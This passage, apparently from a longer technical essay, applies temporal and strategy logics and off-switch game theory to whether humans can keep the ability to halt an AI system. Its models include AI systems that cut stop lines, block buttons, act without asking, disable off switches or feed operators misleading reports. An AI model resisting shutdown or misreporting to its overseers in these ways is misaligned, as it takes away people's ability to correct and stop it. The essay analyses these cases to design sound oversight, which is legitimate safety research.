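⟨·a·⟩G⟨·h·⟩F halted (the AI keeps its strategy)

⟨·a·⟩G·⟩a⟨·⟨·h·⟩F halted (the AI is released, as in ATL)

In *severed*, the first is true and the second is false.

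Control while running also comes out differently. The formula

⟨·a·⟩⟨·h·⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨·h·⟩X halted)

is true in *linked*, even with "cut" among the AI's moves. The AI commits to working, and the human waits and could press at any step. Writing ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in front of the ATL version would achieve nothing, because in ATL ⟨⟨a⟩⟩⟨⟨h⟩⟩ψ is equivalent to ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ψ. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems*, a follow-up from 2008, count equivalences of this kind among the questionable effects of ATL's semantics.

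Searching for a policy takes much more computation than checking a given one. Laroussinie and Markey (2015), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, show that each further level of nested strategy operators adds another exponential to the worst-case time for model checking.

### Which reading suits a trained model

A deployed model's policy is fixed as long as its developer leaves the weights alone, so holding the AI to that policy seems like the natural reading. That reading is also the easiest to misuse, because someone has to know the policy and write it into the formal model.

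Suppose an AI agent works for a thousand steps and then permanently cuts the link that lets a human halt it. An engineer who watched only the first 999 steps might record its policy as "work when linked" and use that policy to prove, wrongly, that the human will always be able to halt the agent. The proof fails even though the agent's weights never changed, because the agent's actions depend on its history and the state *linked* doesn't include that history.

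For a single ability operator in ATL, strategies with memory can guarantee nothing more than memoryless ones. Ågotnes and colleagues show that memory does matter when strategies are irrevocable, and they define separate logics for strategies with and without memory. To fix a policy with memory, they first unfold the model into a tree with one node for each history. Fixing the policy of a language model that conditions on a long conversation requires the same unfolding, or at least states that record everything its moves depend on.

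But partial knowledge of the policy can be enough. The two-step guarantee above relies only on the AI reconnecting when the system is severed. The AI can either work or cut in *linked*, and the human can still halt within two steps from any state.

Some logics are built for partial knowledge of what players will do. *Reasoning about actions meets strategic logics* (Herzig, Lorini and Walther) studies abilities under commitments to play certain actions. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) starts from ATLES, an extension of ATL in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ρ means that A can guarantee an outcome while some players follow the strategies that ρ assigns them. The paper replaces these complete strategies with agent programs. A program is a set of rules, each naming an action that is reasonable for reaching a given goal under a given condition. The agent may follow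 any strategy in which each action comes from a rule that serves one of the agent's current goals.

In their example, two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. One of them can win if its program has rules for moving, picking up gold and dropping it. If the program lacks the rules for picking up gold, the other player may win, although nothing physical has changed. This approach suits software agents whose programmers wrote the rules. A neural network has no rule library to read, so we would need other grounds for assuming that it always reconnects a severed line.

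All of this assumes that the policy stays in force. Ågotnes and colleagues discuss a designer looking for an operating system algorithm that prevents any combination of processes from crashing the machine. They note that this guarantee may be lost if the operating system changes its algorithm at runtime. Similarly, a proof about an AI system's policy may no longer apply after the system is retrained.

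For this case they suggest an operator ⟨⟨A/θ⟩⟩ψ, which means that A has a strategy that guarantees ψ if A follows it until θ becomes true, whatever A does afterwards. Let θ be "retrained", and suppose retraining can happen at any time. The cut-and-reconnect policy then fails, because retraining may happen while the line is cut, and the new policy may never reconnect it. The policy "always work" passes, because the line is intact whenever retraining happens and the human can press.

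The first formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted, also has this meaning in ordinary ATL. The AI's present policy leaves the human able to halt any successor, whenever the successor takes over. Releasing the AI from its present policy, as ATL does, is therefore the right choice for a system that may be retrained or may change its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee is still weak, because the successor may cut the line in its first step, so the human has to press in that same step.

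A fixed policy helps the human only if the human knows what it is, and most of these logics cannot express that knowledge. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes each player's current strategy part of the state, so a formula can refer to "the strategy the AI is using" and express that the human knows it. This logic can express both the revocable and the irrevocable versions of ATL.

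### Strategy logic

Strategy logic (SL) takes a more direct approach and gives strategies names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced the first version in 2007 for turn-based games with two players. The general version, which Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) present in *Reasoning about Strategies*, adds two things to linear-time logic:

- quantifiers over strategies: ∃x, "there is a strategy x", and ∀x, "for every strategy x";
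- bindings: (a, x), "player a uses strategy x".

(They write the quantifiers with double brackets. The signs ∃x and ∀x avoid confusion with ATL's operators.)

Once every player has a strategy, there is only one path, and a linear-time formula is true or false on it. The ATL formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted becomes

∃x∀y (h, x)(a, y) F halted.

There is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, if the human uses x and the AI uses y, the system eventually halts. The two formulas are equivalent because every path that x allows results from some AI strategy. The order of the quantifiers matters because ∀y∃x would let the human choose x knowing y.

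In SL, the difference between releasing the AI and holding it to its strategy is plain to see. ATL's ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted translates to

∃y∀x (a, y)(h, x) G ∃x′∀y′ (h, x′)(a, y′) F halted.

The inner part gives both players new strategies. To hold the AI to y, we leave out its second binding:

∃y∀x (a, y)(h, x) G ∃x′ (h, x′) F halted.

A name can also appear in several bindings. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of two agents with a common strategy for avoiding a failure whatever a third agent does:

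∃x∀y (α, x)(β, x)(γ, y) G¬fail.

ATL's ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩ lets each member of the coalition have a different strategy. The difference between separate and shared strategies could matter when two players, a₁ and a₂, are copies of one trained model and run the same policy. A human h who faces them needs only ∃x∀y (h, x)(a₁, y)(a₂, y) F halted, that is, a strategy x that eventually leads to a halt whatever policy y both copies run. This is easier to satisfy than a guarantee against two policies chosen separately.

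### One rule for control and usefulness

People who deploy an AI system want to stay in control of it and to get some use out of it. In the stop-line model, pressing at once secures control but, as we saw, makes the system useless. A human who always waits gets plenty of use if the AI keeps working, and loses control if it cuts the line. What we'd like is a single rule for the human that

- keeps the system either linked or off, whatever the AI does, and
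- lets the system run forever with at least one AI strategy.

With a proposition "severed" that is true only in *severed*, SL can express this:

∃x(∀y (h, x)(a, y) G¬severed ∧ ∃z (h, x)(a, z) G¬halted).

The same x appears in both halves. The natural attempt in ATL is

⟨⟨h⟩⟩G¬severed ∧ ⟨⟨h, a⟩⟩G¬halted.

This formula is true in *linked*. The first half is true because the human can press, and the second because the human can wait while the AI works. These are two different human strategies, and the formula does not require them to be the same.

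The SL formula is false in *linked* because no x makes both halves true. Every rule starts with the human either pressing or waiting. If x starts with a press, the system is off after one step, whatever z is. If x starts with waiting, the AI can cut the line immediately.

No ATL formula can express the same requirement. We can prove this by changing the model slightly so that the human has a third move, "arm", which sets a tripwire for one step.

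| State | Human's move | AI's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| linked | arm | work | linked |
| linked | arm | cut | off |

In the other two states, arming has the same effect as waiting. The SL formula is now true in *linked* because the human can use the rule of arming at every step. The system is then never severed, and if the AI always works, it runs forever.

Yet no ATL formula changes its truth value when we add this move. A coalition's one-step guarantees depend on the sets of states to which its moves can confine the system. Arming confines the system to *linked* or *off*, but pressing already confined it to *off* alone, which is a stronger guarantee. For the AI, working still confines the system to *linked* or *off*, and cutting still confines it to *severed* or *off*. Together the players can reach the same states as before. Models that match in this way are called bisimilar,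 and Ågotnes and colleagues prove that they satisfy the same ATL formulas. Since the SL formula is false in one model and true in the other, ATL cannot express it.

Testing the two designs with ATL formulas alone would show no difference between them, although a customer who wants both control and usefulness should choose the tripwire. Even ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false in both models, because a careless human can still wait unarmed. Control while running is also false in both, because an AI that cuts an armed line shuts the system down and the human can't keep it running. The SL formula allows this, since it only requires that some AI strategy lets the system run.

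Strategy contexts can express the requirement too:

⟨·h·⟩(¬⟨·a·⟩F severed ∧ ⟨·a·⟩G¬halted).

The human's strategy stays in the context, so both occurrences of ⟨·a·⟩ are about an AI that faces the same human rule.

Expressive power has a price. According to Mogavero and colleagues, the cost of checking SL formulas grows by a further exponential with each alternation between ∃ and ∀. They also study one-goal SL, a fragment in which each block of quantifiers governs a single temporal goal, and which costs no more to check than ATL* in the worst case. The control-and-usefulness formula lies outside that fragment because two goals share x. We can still check this particular formula quickly:

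1. Find the states from which the human can avoid *severed* forever. In the stop-line model these are *linked* and *off*.
2. In those states, delete every human move that could lead out of the set. This removes "wait" in *linked*.
3. Look for a path through the remaining moves that never halts. With only "press" left there is none. With "arm" there is one, on which the human arms and the AI works forever.

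If such a path exists, the human's rule is to follow it as long as the AI does and to switch to any safe strategy once the AI departs from it.

The usefulness half of the requirement guarantees only that some AI strategy keeps the system running, and the customer's AI may use a different one. If we know that AI's policy, we can replace z with it and keep ∀y in the first half. The AI is then useful to the human as it is today, and the human stays in control even if the AI changes.

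### Giving control away

In every formula so far, each player's moves in a given state are fixed. But people hand their powers to others, as operators of AI systems do whenever they let an agent approve its own actions.

Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, study this in a logic called DCL-PC. In its models, exactly one agent controls each true-or-false variable. The formula ◇_C φ means that the agents in C can make φ true by changing their variables while everything else stays the same, and □_C φ means that φ stays true whatever C does with its variables. The logic adds the transfer i ⇝_p j, in which agent i gives control of variable p to agent j without changing p's value.

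An agent can transfer only what it controls. Suppose the system runs as long as a variable "run" is true, and the human controls it. After h ⇝_run a, the human can no longer stop the system. The human cannot take the variable back either, because the transfer a ⇝_run h is the AI's to make. For a safer arrangement, let the system run only while two variables, "run" and "permit", are both true. The human can hand over "run" and keep "permit", and then

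◇_h□_a ¬(run ∧ permit)

remains true: the human sets "permit" to false, and nothing the AI does with "run" restarts the system.

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish first-order control, which is control over facts, from second-order control, which is control over what other agents can control. One of their formulas expresses that agent i can give its variables to j one at a time until j is able to achieve some goal. For an overseer we can add a condition on what is left afterwards:

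⟨while ¬◇_a task, give a one of h's variables⟩ ◇_h□_a ¬running.

The human can hand over variables until the AI can do the task, and keep the ability to stop the AI at the end. Model checking for DCL-PC is PSPACE-complete, no harder than for the same logic without transfers.

*Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) adds a delegation operator to ATL. The formula ⟨i ⊑ Γ⟩φ means that agent i can divide its powers among a set Γ of new sub-agents so that φ holds. The sub-agents replace i, and together they have exactly the powers i had. The operator could also describe an AI system that splits its work among subagents. In one of the paper's examples, agent i can open a lock and agent j cannot. If i is split into "i without the key" and "the key", then i without the key can't open the lock, but j together with the key can. The formula for this example expresses that the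 ability is alienable, meaning it can pass from one agent to another.

A stop key works the same way, so a supervisor who gives it to someone else also hands over the ability to halt the system. Guelev also shows that an agent can always divide an ability among sub-agents so that a majority of them must act together to use it, which would suit a stop that requires two out of three operators.

An ordinary ATL model can also include handovers, if the modeller makes "hand over the button" one of the human's moves. Whether the requirement permits them then depends on whether it starts with ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G or ∀G. Suppose the AI can never cut the line, but the human can hand over the button and has no way to get it back. The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true, because the human can keep the button. The standing ability to halt, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted, is false, because ∀G also covers the states that the human's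 own decisions lead to. Adopting it as a requirement therefore rules out every handover that the human cannot reverse.

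## Treating the AI as an adversary

In a coalition-ability property, "whatever the AI does" means every strategy available to the AI in the model, so nobody has to know the AI's goals. A proof that the human can force a halt covers both an AI that would help with the halt and one that would do anything to prevent it. This is an advantage for systems whose goals emerge from training, since the developer may not know what those goals are.

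The drawback is that the human faces a very strong opponent, as *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) shows. To check whether a coalition A can guarantee an outcome, the paper turns the model into a turn-based game between two players. One picks the moves for everyone in A. The other sees those moves and then picks the moves for everyone else. The coalition has a winning strategy in the original model exactly when the player acting for A has one in this game.

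In ATL, the opponent controls everyone except the human and reacts to the human's move as if it had known it in advance. Suppose a halt request reaches the system if either of two relays passes it on, and two competing companies run the relays. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false because both relays might drop every message, and the logic does not account for the companies having no reason to work together. The modeller can put one relay, r, on the human's side and check ⟨⟨h, r⟩⟩F halted instead. This formula is true, but it assumes that r cooperates perfectly, because ATL treats each player as either a complete ally or a complete enemy.

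The opponent is weak in only one respect, which is that it has no moves except those the modeller listed.

### Two buttons

The earlier example of two stop lines shows how much the human's ability to halt the system depends on what the AI knows in advance. In a version with buttons, the human presses left or right at each step while the AI blocks one of the two, and the system halts if the human presses the unblocked button.

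| State | Human presses | AI blocks | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | left | left | running |
| running | left | right | off |
| running | right | left | off |
| running | right | right | running |
| off | any | any | off |

⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false in *running*. Pressing left fails if the AI blocks left, and pressing right fails if it blocks right, so for any rule the human follows, there is a path on which the AI happens to block every press.

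As with the stop lines, the AI can't guarantee anything either, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X¬halted is also false.

In strategy logic, the false formula is ∃x∀y (h, x)(a, y) F halted. If we swap the quantifiers, we get

∀y∃x (a, y)(h, x) F halted,

which is true. Every AI strategy y blocks some particular button at the first step, and a human who knows y presses the other one. The two formulas describe the same buttons and differ only in who gets to plan around whom.

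Newman (2025), in *ATL with Dependent Strategies*, adds the order of moves to the ability operator. Each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ includes a list of the players, who choose their moves in that order at each step, each seeing the earlier choices. In the two-button model, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is true with the order (a, h) and false with the order (h, a). Fixing the order removes the stalemate, because one side or the other can then always force its outcome at the next step.

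With only two players, specifying the order of moves adds nothing that ATL couldn't already express. The statement that the human can eventually force a halt when moving second is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬halted, the claim that the AI cannot prevent a halt. With three players, specifying the order can express more than ATL can. For example, the order (a₁, h, a₂) describes a human who sees what one AI system has done and must commit before the other one moves. Even with this added detail, Newman's model checking takes polynomial time when the model lists its transitions explicitly.

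The right order of moves depends on the equipment. If a lamp shows which button is blocked and the AI cannot change the block afterwards, the human moves second and can always halt the system. If software can detect a press and block it before it takes effect, the AI moves second, and ATL's pessimistic result that the human cannot guarantee a halt is correct.

In the table, neither player sees the other's move, and the human can toss a coin, an option that ATL leaves out. A fair coin gives each press a one-half chance of working, whatever the AI has observed so far. The probability of a halt within n presses is 1 − 2^(−n), which for n = 10 is 1023/1024, or about 99.9%. On average the human needs two presses. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is still false in ATL, because there is a path, with probability zero, on which the AI blocks every press.

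The coin has to be real, or at least unpredictable to the AI. A human who alternates between left and right never halts an AI that expects the pattern. A moderate bias does little damage. If the human presses left 60% of the time and the AI always blocks left, at least one of ten presses still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6^10, about 99.4%. Limited time is a bigger problem than bias. If the AI can do irreversible damage after three steps, a fair coin stops it in time with probability 87.5%, which few people would accept for an emergency stop.

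Some strategy logics handle probabilities, but Murano and colleagues point out that checking them is undecidable in general and feasible only when strategies are memoryless. This restriction still allows strategies that toss a coin at every step, because doing so needs no memory.

### The AI as a rational player

The main alternative is to assume that the AI has goals and beliefs and to work out what it would choose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can do something worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action is harmful. The robot has three options:

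- it can act at once and bypass the human;
- it can wait, so that the human either allows the action or switches the robot off;
- it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its objective is to maximise the human's utility.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot waits, and the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is harmful, the expected value is 9. So the robot should wait, even though it is 90% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

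This is because the human's decision carries information about U. If the off switch triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) accounts for human error by assuming that the human makes the right choice with some probability, which may differ between good and harmful actions. The robot compares the benefit it expects to lose if the human stops a good action with the harm it expects the human to prevent. If the lost benefit is larger, and acting is better than switching off, the robot acts without asking.

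With a human who is right 80% of the time, the robot in our example expects to lose 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 by waiting and to avoid 0.1 × 50 × 0.8 = 4 in harm, so it waits. If the robot estimated the harmful outcome at −20 instead of −50, the harm avoided would fall to 1.6 and the robot would act, even though the human's reliability and the off switch were unchanged.

With more specific assumptions, the result is an exact threshold. Let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let the human allow the action with probability

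e^(U/β) / (e^(U/β) + 1).

The number β measures the human's irrationality. When β is near 0 the human almost always chooses correctly, and when it is very large the human is close to tossing a coin. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

If μ is above this range the robot acts without asking, and if μ is below it the robot switches itself off.

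The proof is short. Take μ ≥ 0, so that the best alternative to waiting is acting. The two differ only if the human stops the action, which happens with probability 1/(e^(U/β) + 1), and then the robot forgoes U. The advantage of waiting is therefore the expected value of −U/(e^(U/β) + 1), which we can rewrite as

−[U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β))] · e^(−U/2β).

Multiplying the normal distribution by e^(−U/2β) shifts it down by σ²/(2β) and scales it by a positive constant. The expression in square brackets takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average over the shifted distribution is zero exactly when that distribution is centred on zero, which happens when μ = σ²/(2β). Waiting is better when μ is below this value, and acting is better when μ is above it. The case of negative μ follows by a symmetry argument.

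With σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a robot with μ = 0.4 waits and one with μ = 0.6 acts. If the second robot has a more careful overseer, with β = 0.5, the threshold rises to 1 and it waits too. But a robot that becomes more certain about what people want has less reason to let them stop it. If σ falls from 1 to 0.5 while β stays at 1, the threshold drops to 0.125, and even the robot with μ = 0.4 acts without asking.

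Denying a human the off switch can be the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers can't simply make a robot more uncertain to be safe. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Additional uncertainty makes it defer more and achieve less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

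An ATL checker would reject this robot for every value of μ, σ and β. As long as the robot has the move "act at once", the human can't guarantee anything before the robot uses it.

### Robots that defer alone and not together

The threshold applies to one robot and one human. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two agents would each defer to the human if the other were switched off, but both bypass the human when they play together.

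A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each handled by a different agent. Each agent can launch its own campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would be worth alone. Both agents want the firm to profit, but they disagree about what the campaigns are worth. Each thinks that its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with variance 1. The manager knows the true values and chooses with β = 1.

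Since 0.48 is less than 0.5, either agent would defer if it were alone. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents wait. Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Neither then gains by changing, and this is the game's only equilibrium in which the agents don't randomise. Both agents have lower expected values than if both had waited. Each agent acts because, if it waits, the manager may run only the other campaign.

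We can get the same answer from the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other agent acts, an agent's choice depends on the difference its own action makes. For agent 1, this difference is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). If the two values are independent, agent 1 believes this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold is 0.16 and agent 1 acts. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the threshold is 0.36, so agent 2 also acts.

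The problem disappears if the actions' combined value is the sum of their separate values. Agents that defer individually then also defer together, however many there are. But a small bonus for acting together can break this. If running both campaigns adds 0.15 to the sum, an agent with μ = 0.4 behaves as if μ were 0.55 and stops deferring when the other agent acts. Apart from the additive case, the analysis covers two agents who move once, simultaneously and without communicating, under a single human. It also considers only equilibria without randomisation. How far the result carries over to larger groups of agents that communicate is an open question.

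Adding agents can have odd effects even without a bonus. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict and can each ask for supervision. In some cases, an agent asks for supervision more as the human becomes less reliable.

Worst-case guarantees carry over to larger systems. If the human can force a halt against every move the surroundings could make, the guarantee holds whether those moves come from one AI system or ten.

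### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to many steps and doesn't rely on the AI being uncertain about human preferences. At each step, the AI chooses between playing and asking. The paper's main theorem is that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in a single state, the switch cannot make the human worse off.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that both players share a single function, and whenever either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the function does. The second is the "ask-burden" assumption, that apart from any change in this shared function, the human loses nothing when the AI asks less often. The proof then takes two lines. The AI's gain equals the rise in the shared function, and the human's value changes by that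 same rise plus a nonnegative amount.

Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the AI and the human the same reward. The theorem is then hardly surprising, since anything that increases the AI's value also increases the human's by definition.

The project also proves a version for players whose rewards differ. If each player's reward stays within κ of a common reward at every step, a switch that benefits the AI reduces the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. The penalty for a safety violation in the project's gridworld experiment is 50, so a small disagreement at each step can add up to almost as much as a violation.

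In that experiment, an agent had learned a route before lava appeared on it, and the simulated human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Training reduced violations from about 15% to zero, and by the end both players intervened about 28% of the time. In another experiment, one language model did office-style tasks with tools such as email and payments, a second played the human, and both trained on the same reward. The AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. These results are encouraging evidence that two cooperative players can learn to coordinate, but they don't test what happens when the AI's goals differ from the overseer's.

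The project is aimed at cases where people trust a system too much or can't keep up with its decisions. It is meant to complement work on AI systems that deliberately subvert oversight.

### What each approach gets wrong

The best argument for the worst-case approach is that people usually know less about an AI's goals than about any other part of the system. The off-switch theorems assume a robot whose objective is the human's utility. If a robot has some other objective, and being switched off would prevent it from achieving that objective, then the human's decision gives it no information relevant to that objective, and it has a strong incentive to bypass the human. Even if a robot behaves well in testing, people may not be able to tell which kind of objective it has.

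The right goal isn't enough if the parameter values are wrong. Suppose a designer believes that σ = β = 1 and μ = 0.4, so μ is below the threshold of 0.5. If training has produced a robot with σ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.32, and the robot acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to act.

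However, the worst-case approach rejects every system that has a dangerous move, including systems that would never use it. Where forced intervention is impossible or impractical, as in *The Oversight Game*, a formula that requires an override is false regardless of how the AI was trained, so it can't help anyone choose between a deferential system and a hostile one. The worst-case approach also rejects the two-button system, even though a person who chooses buttons by coin flip can halt it within ten presses with probability 99.9%.

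How strict to be depends largely on the consequences of a mistake. Rejecting a good system wastes a useful product, while accepting a bad one may mean losing control of it. The worst case seems the right standard for the last means of stopping a system, and it is often practical there because a stop circuit can be small and simple. It would be excessive for thousands of routine decisions a day, where the AI's incentive to ask may be the only safeguard.

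People shouldn't mix the two without saying so. A modeller might argue that the robot has no incentive to act without asking, delete that move from the model, and then prove that the human can always halt the robot "whatever it does". The proof would be valid for the smaller model, but the result would depend on μ, σ and β, which would not appear in the formula.

### Assumptions in the formula

It is more honest to put the assumption into the formula. In ATL*, we can write

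⟨⟨h⟩⟩(GF¬severed → F halted),

which means that the human has a strategy that eventually halts the system on every path where the AI leaves the stop line intact again and again. It is true in every state of the stop-line model, for the same reason that the standing ability to halt is true in Fair ATL. But now anyone who reads the requirement can see the fairness assumption and object to it.

A formula like "if the assumption holds, then the goal holds" is also true when the assumption fails, so the human's side can sometimes satisfy it by breaking the assumption. For example, an operator can satisfy a requirement that begins "if the control room always has power" by cutting the power. The assumption should therefore concern things that the human's side can't affect.

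Murano and colleagues illustrate another weakness with an electricity grid. The formula requires the utility companies to have a strategy that keeps the grid always stable if all consumers always stay within their agreed limits. If a single consumer exceeds the limit once, the companies no longer have to keep the grid stable, and the formula is true even if the grid collapses permanently.

Their remedy is robust ATL, which replaces true and false with five values. For a statement of the form "p always holds", the values from best to worst are that p holds

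- at every step;
- at all but finitely many steps;
- infinitely often;
- at least once;
- never.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p receives the best value that the coalition can guarantee. This already distinguishes stop lines that plain ATL lumps together. Take the requirement ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted, that the human can always halt the system at the next step, and evaluate it in *linked* for four versions of the stop-line model:

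| What the AI can do to the line | Plain ATL | Robust ATL: the human has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| cut it and leave it cut | false | at least once |
| cut it any number of times, but must reconnect it one step later | false | infinitely often |
| cut it only once, and must reconnect it one step later | false | at all but finitely many steps |
| nothing | true | at every step |

Robust ATL also changes the meaning of "if … then". An implication is fully true when the goal's value on this scale is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise it takes the goal's value. When an implication is fully true, small violations of the assumption therefore lead only to small violations of the goal. In the grid formula, this means that finitely many breaches by consumers can lead to only finitely many moments of instability.

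The same idea applies to oversight. Suppose an AI agent should report every action, and the operator's display should always be correct. One display design is wrong only at the steps where a report is missing, while another freezes permanently after the first missing report. The plain formula "if the agent always reports, the display is always correct" is true of both designs. In robust ATL, it is fully true of the first design but has only the value "at least once" for the second, provided that the second display was correct at the start.

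None of this makes model checking harder in the worst case. Model checking takes polynomial time for robust ATL, as it does for ATL. The grid and display formulas need the larger logic robust ATL*, which has the same doubly exponential worst case as ATL*.

The scale suits requirements about long stretches of time, and "small" on it means only "finitely many", so a million steps without a working stop line count the same as one. If an AI agent makes one unauthorised payment and never another, it violates "no payment is happening" at only one step, and the requirement still gets the second-best value. If an outcome must never happen, the requirement needs the best value, and the human must be able to guarantee that value against every move in the model, as in ordinary ATL.

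## What the human can see, work out and do in time

Standard ATL assumes that every player always knows the current state, so a strategy may prescribe different moves in two states that look identical on the operator's screen. Real operators see only a dashboard, some logs and whatever the AI reports.

Suppose a system halts when the operator types the right code. It runs in one of two modes, which look the same on the screen. The AI's moves make no difference here.

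| State | Human types A | Human types B | Human waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| mode A | off | disabled | mode A |
| mode B | disabled | off | mode B |

In *off* the system has halted for good. In *disabled* it runs for good, because the wrong code has broken the stop.

The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is true in mode A, where typing A halts the system, and in mode B, where typing B does, so an ATL checker would pass this design. But an operator who can't tell the modes apart has to do the same thing in both, and no action halts the system in both. Typing A breaks the stop mechanism in mode B, typing B breaks it in mode A, and waiting doesn't halt the system in either. Tossing a coin helps much less than it did with two buttons, because a wrong guess leaves no second try.

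### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which

*Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, uses game structures that also record which states each player can tell apart. The relation q ∼ₕ q′ means that states q and q′ look the same to player h. The same moves must be available to h in both states, since h could otherwise use the difference to tell them apart. A strategy is uniform if it picks the same move in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart. For a player without memory, these situations are states. For a player with memory, they are histories, and two histories look alike if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step.

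Restricting the operator to uniform strategies isn't quite enough to rule out the two-code design. "Always type A" is a uniform strategy, and if the system happens to be in mode A, it works. We also have to say from which states the strategy must succeed. Bulling and colleagues distinguish four things that "h can guarantee the outcome" might mean:

1. Some rule guarantees the outcome, though h may be unable to follow it.
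2. Some uniform strategy guarantees it from the actual state.
3. h knows that some uniform strategy guarantees it, perhaps without knowing which one.
4. There is a uniform strategy that h knows will guarantee it, because it succeeds from every state that looks like the actual one.

The first three readings are true in mode A. The fourth is false because the operator knows that one of the two codes will halt the system but does not know which one. If the screen also looked the same in *disabled*, the third would be false too, because the operator could not be sure that either code still worked.

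Logicians call the third reading *de dicto* and the fourth *de re*. According to Bulling and colleagues, the fourth is closest to the ordinary meaning of ability, while the second suits machines and programs. A stop button that people will use requires the fourth reading, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ has that meaning from here on unless we say otherwise.

With this fourth reading, the ability operator can also express knowledge. The formula Kₕ p, meaning "h knows that p", is equivalent to ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(p U p), because p U p is true exactly when p is true now, and the fourth reading requires it to be true in every state that looks to h like the present one. We can therefore write ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F Kₕ halted to require that the human operator can halt the system and know that it has halted.

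Alur and colleagues set a stricter rule in their version of ATL with incomplete information. They allow the formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F p only if h can observe p, because otherwise h could not tell whether the task was done. That seems too strict for an emergency stop, which should work even when the control room's screens are dark.

### Halting at all, and halting only in danger

If the AI cannot cut the stop line, an operator who sees nothing can still halt the system by pressing the stop button at every step. This strategy is uniform and succeeds from every state, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true even though the operator never learns whether the system was dangerous or whether it has stopped.

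People usually want to stop a system when it is dangerous and otherwise leave it running. Consider a system that can be *calm*, *dangerous* or *off*. Pressing turns it off from either running state. If the human waits, the AI's move determines whether the next state is calm or dangerous. With a proposition "danger" that is true only in the dangerous state, the requirement in ATL* is

⟨⟨h⟩⟩G(X halted ↔ (halted ∨ danger)),

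where ↔ means "exactly when". At every step, the system is halted next if it is halted already or there is danger now, and otherwise it keeps running.

An operator who can see the danger can meet this requirement by pressing the stop button when the system is dangerous and waiting when it is calm. No strategy works for an operator who can't see the danger. At any step, the AI could have made the system calm or dangerous, and the operator would have seen the same things either way, so memory doesn't help. Pressing might therefore stop a calm system, and waiting might leave a dangerous one running.

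A working button is enough to let the operator halt the system, but halting it only in danger also requires a working sensor. If the display shows only what the AI reports, the AI determines what the operator sees, whether it misreports accidentally or deliberately. In the worst case, it sends the same report in the safe and dangerous states, and the formula is false even though the AI has no control over the button.

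### An AI that shares the human's goal and still doesn't ask

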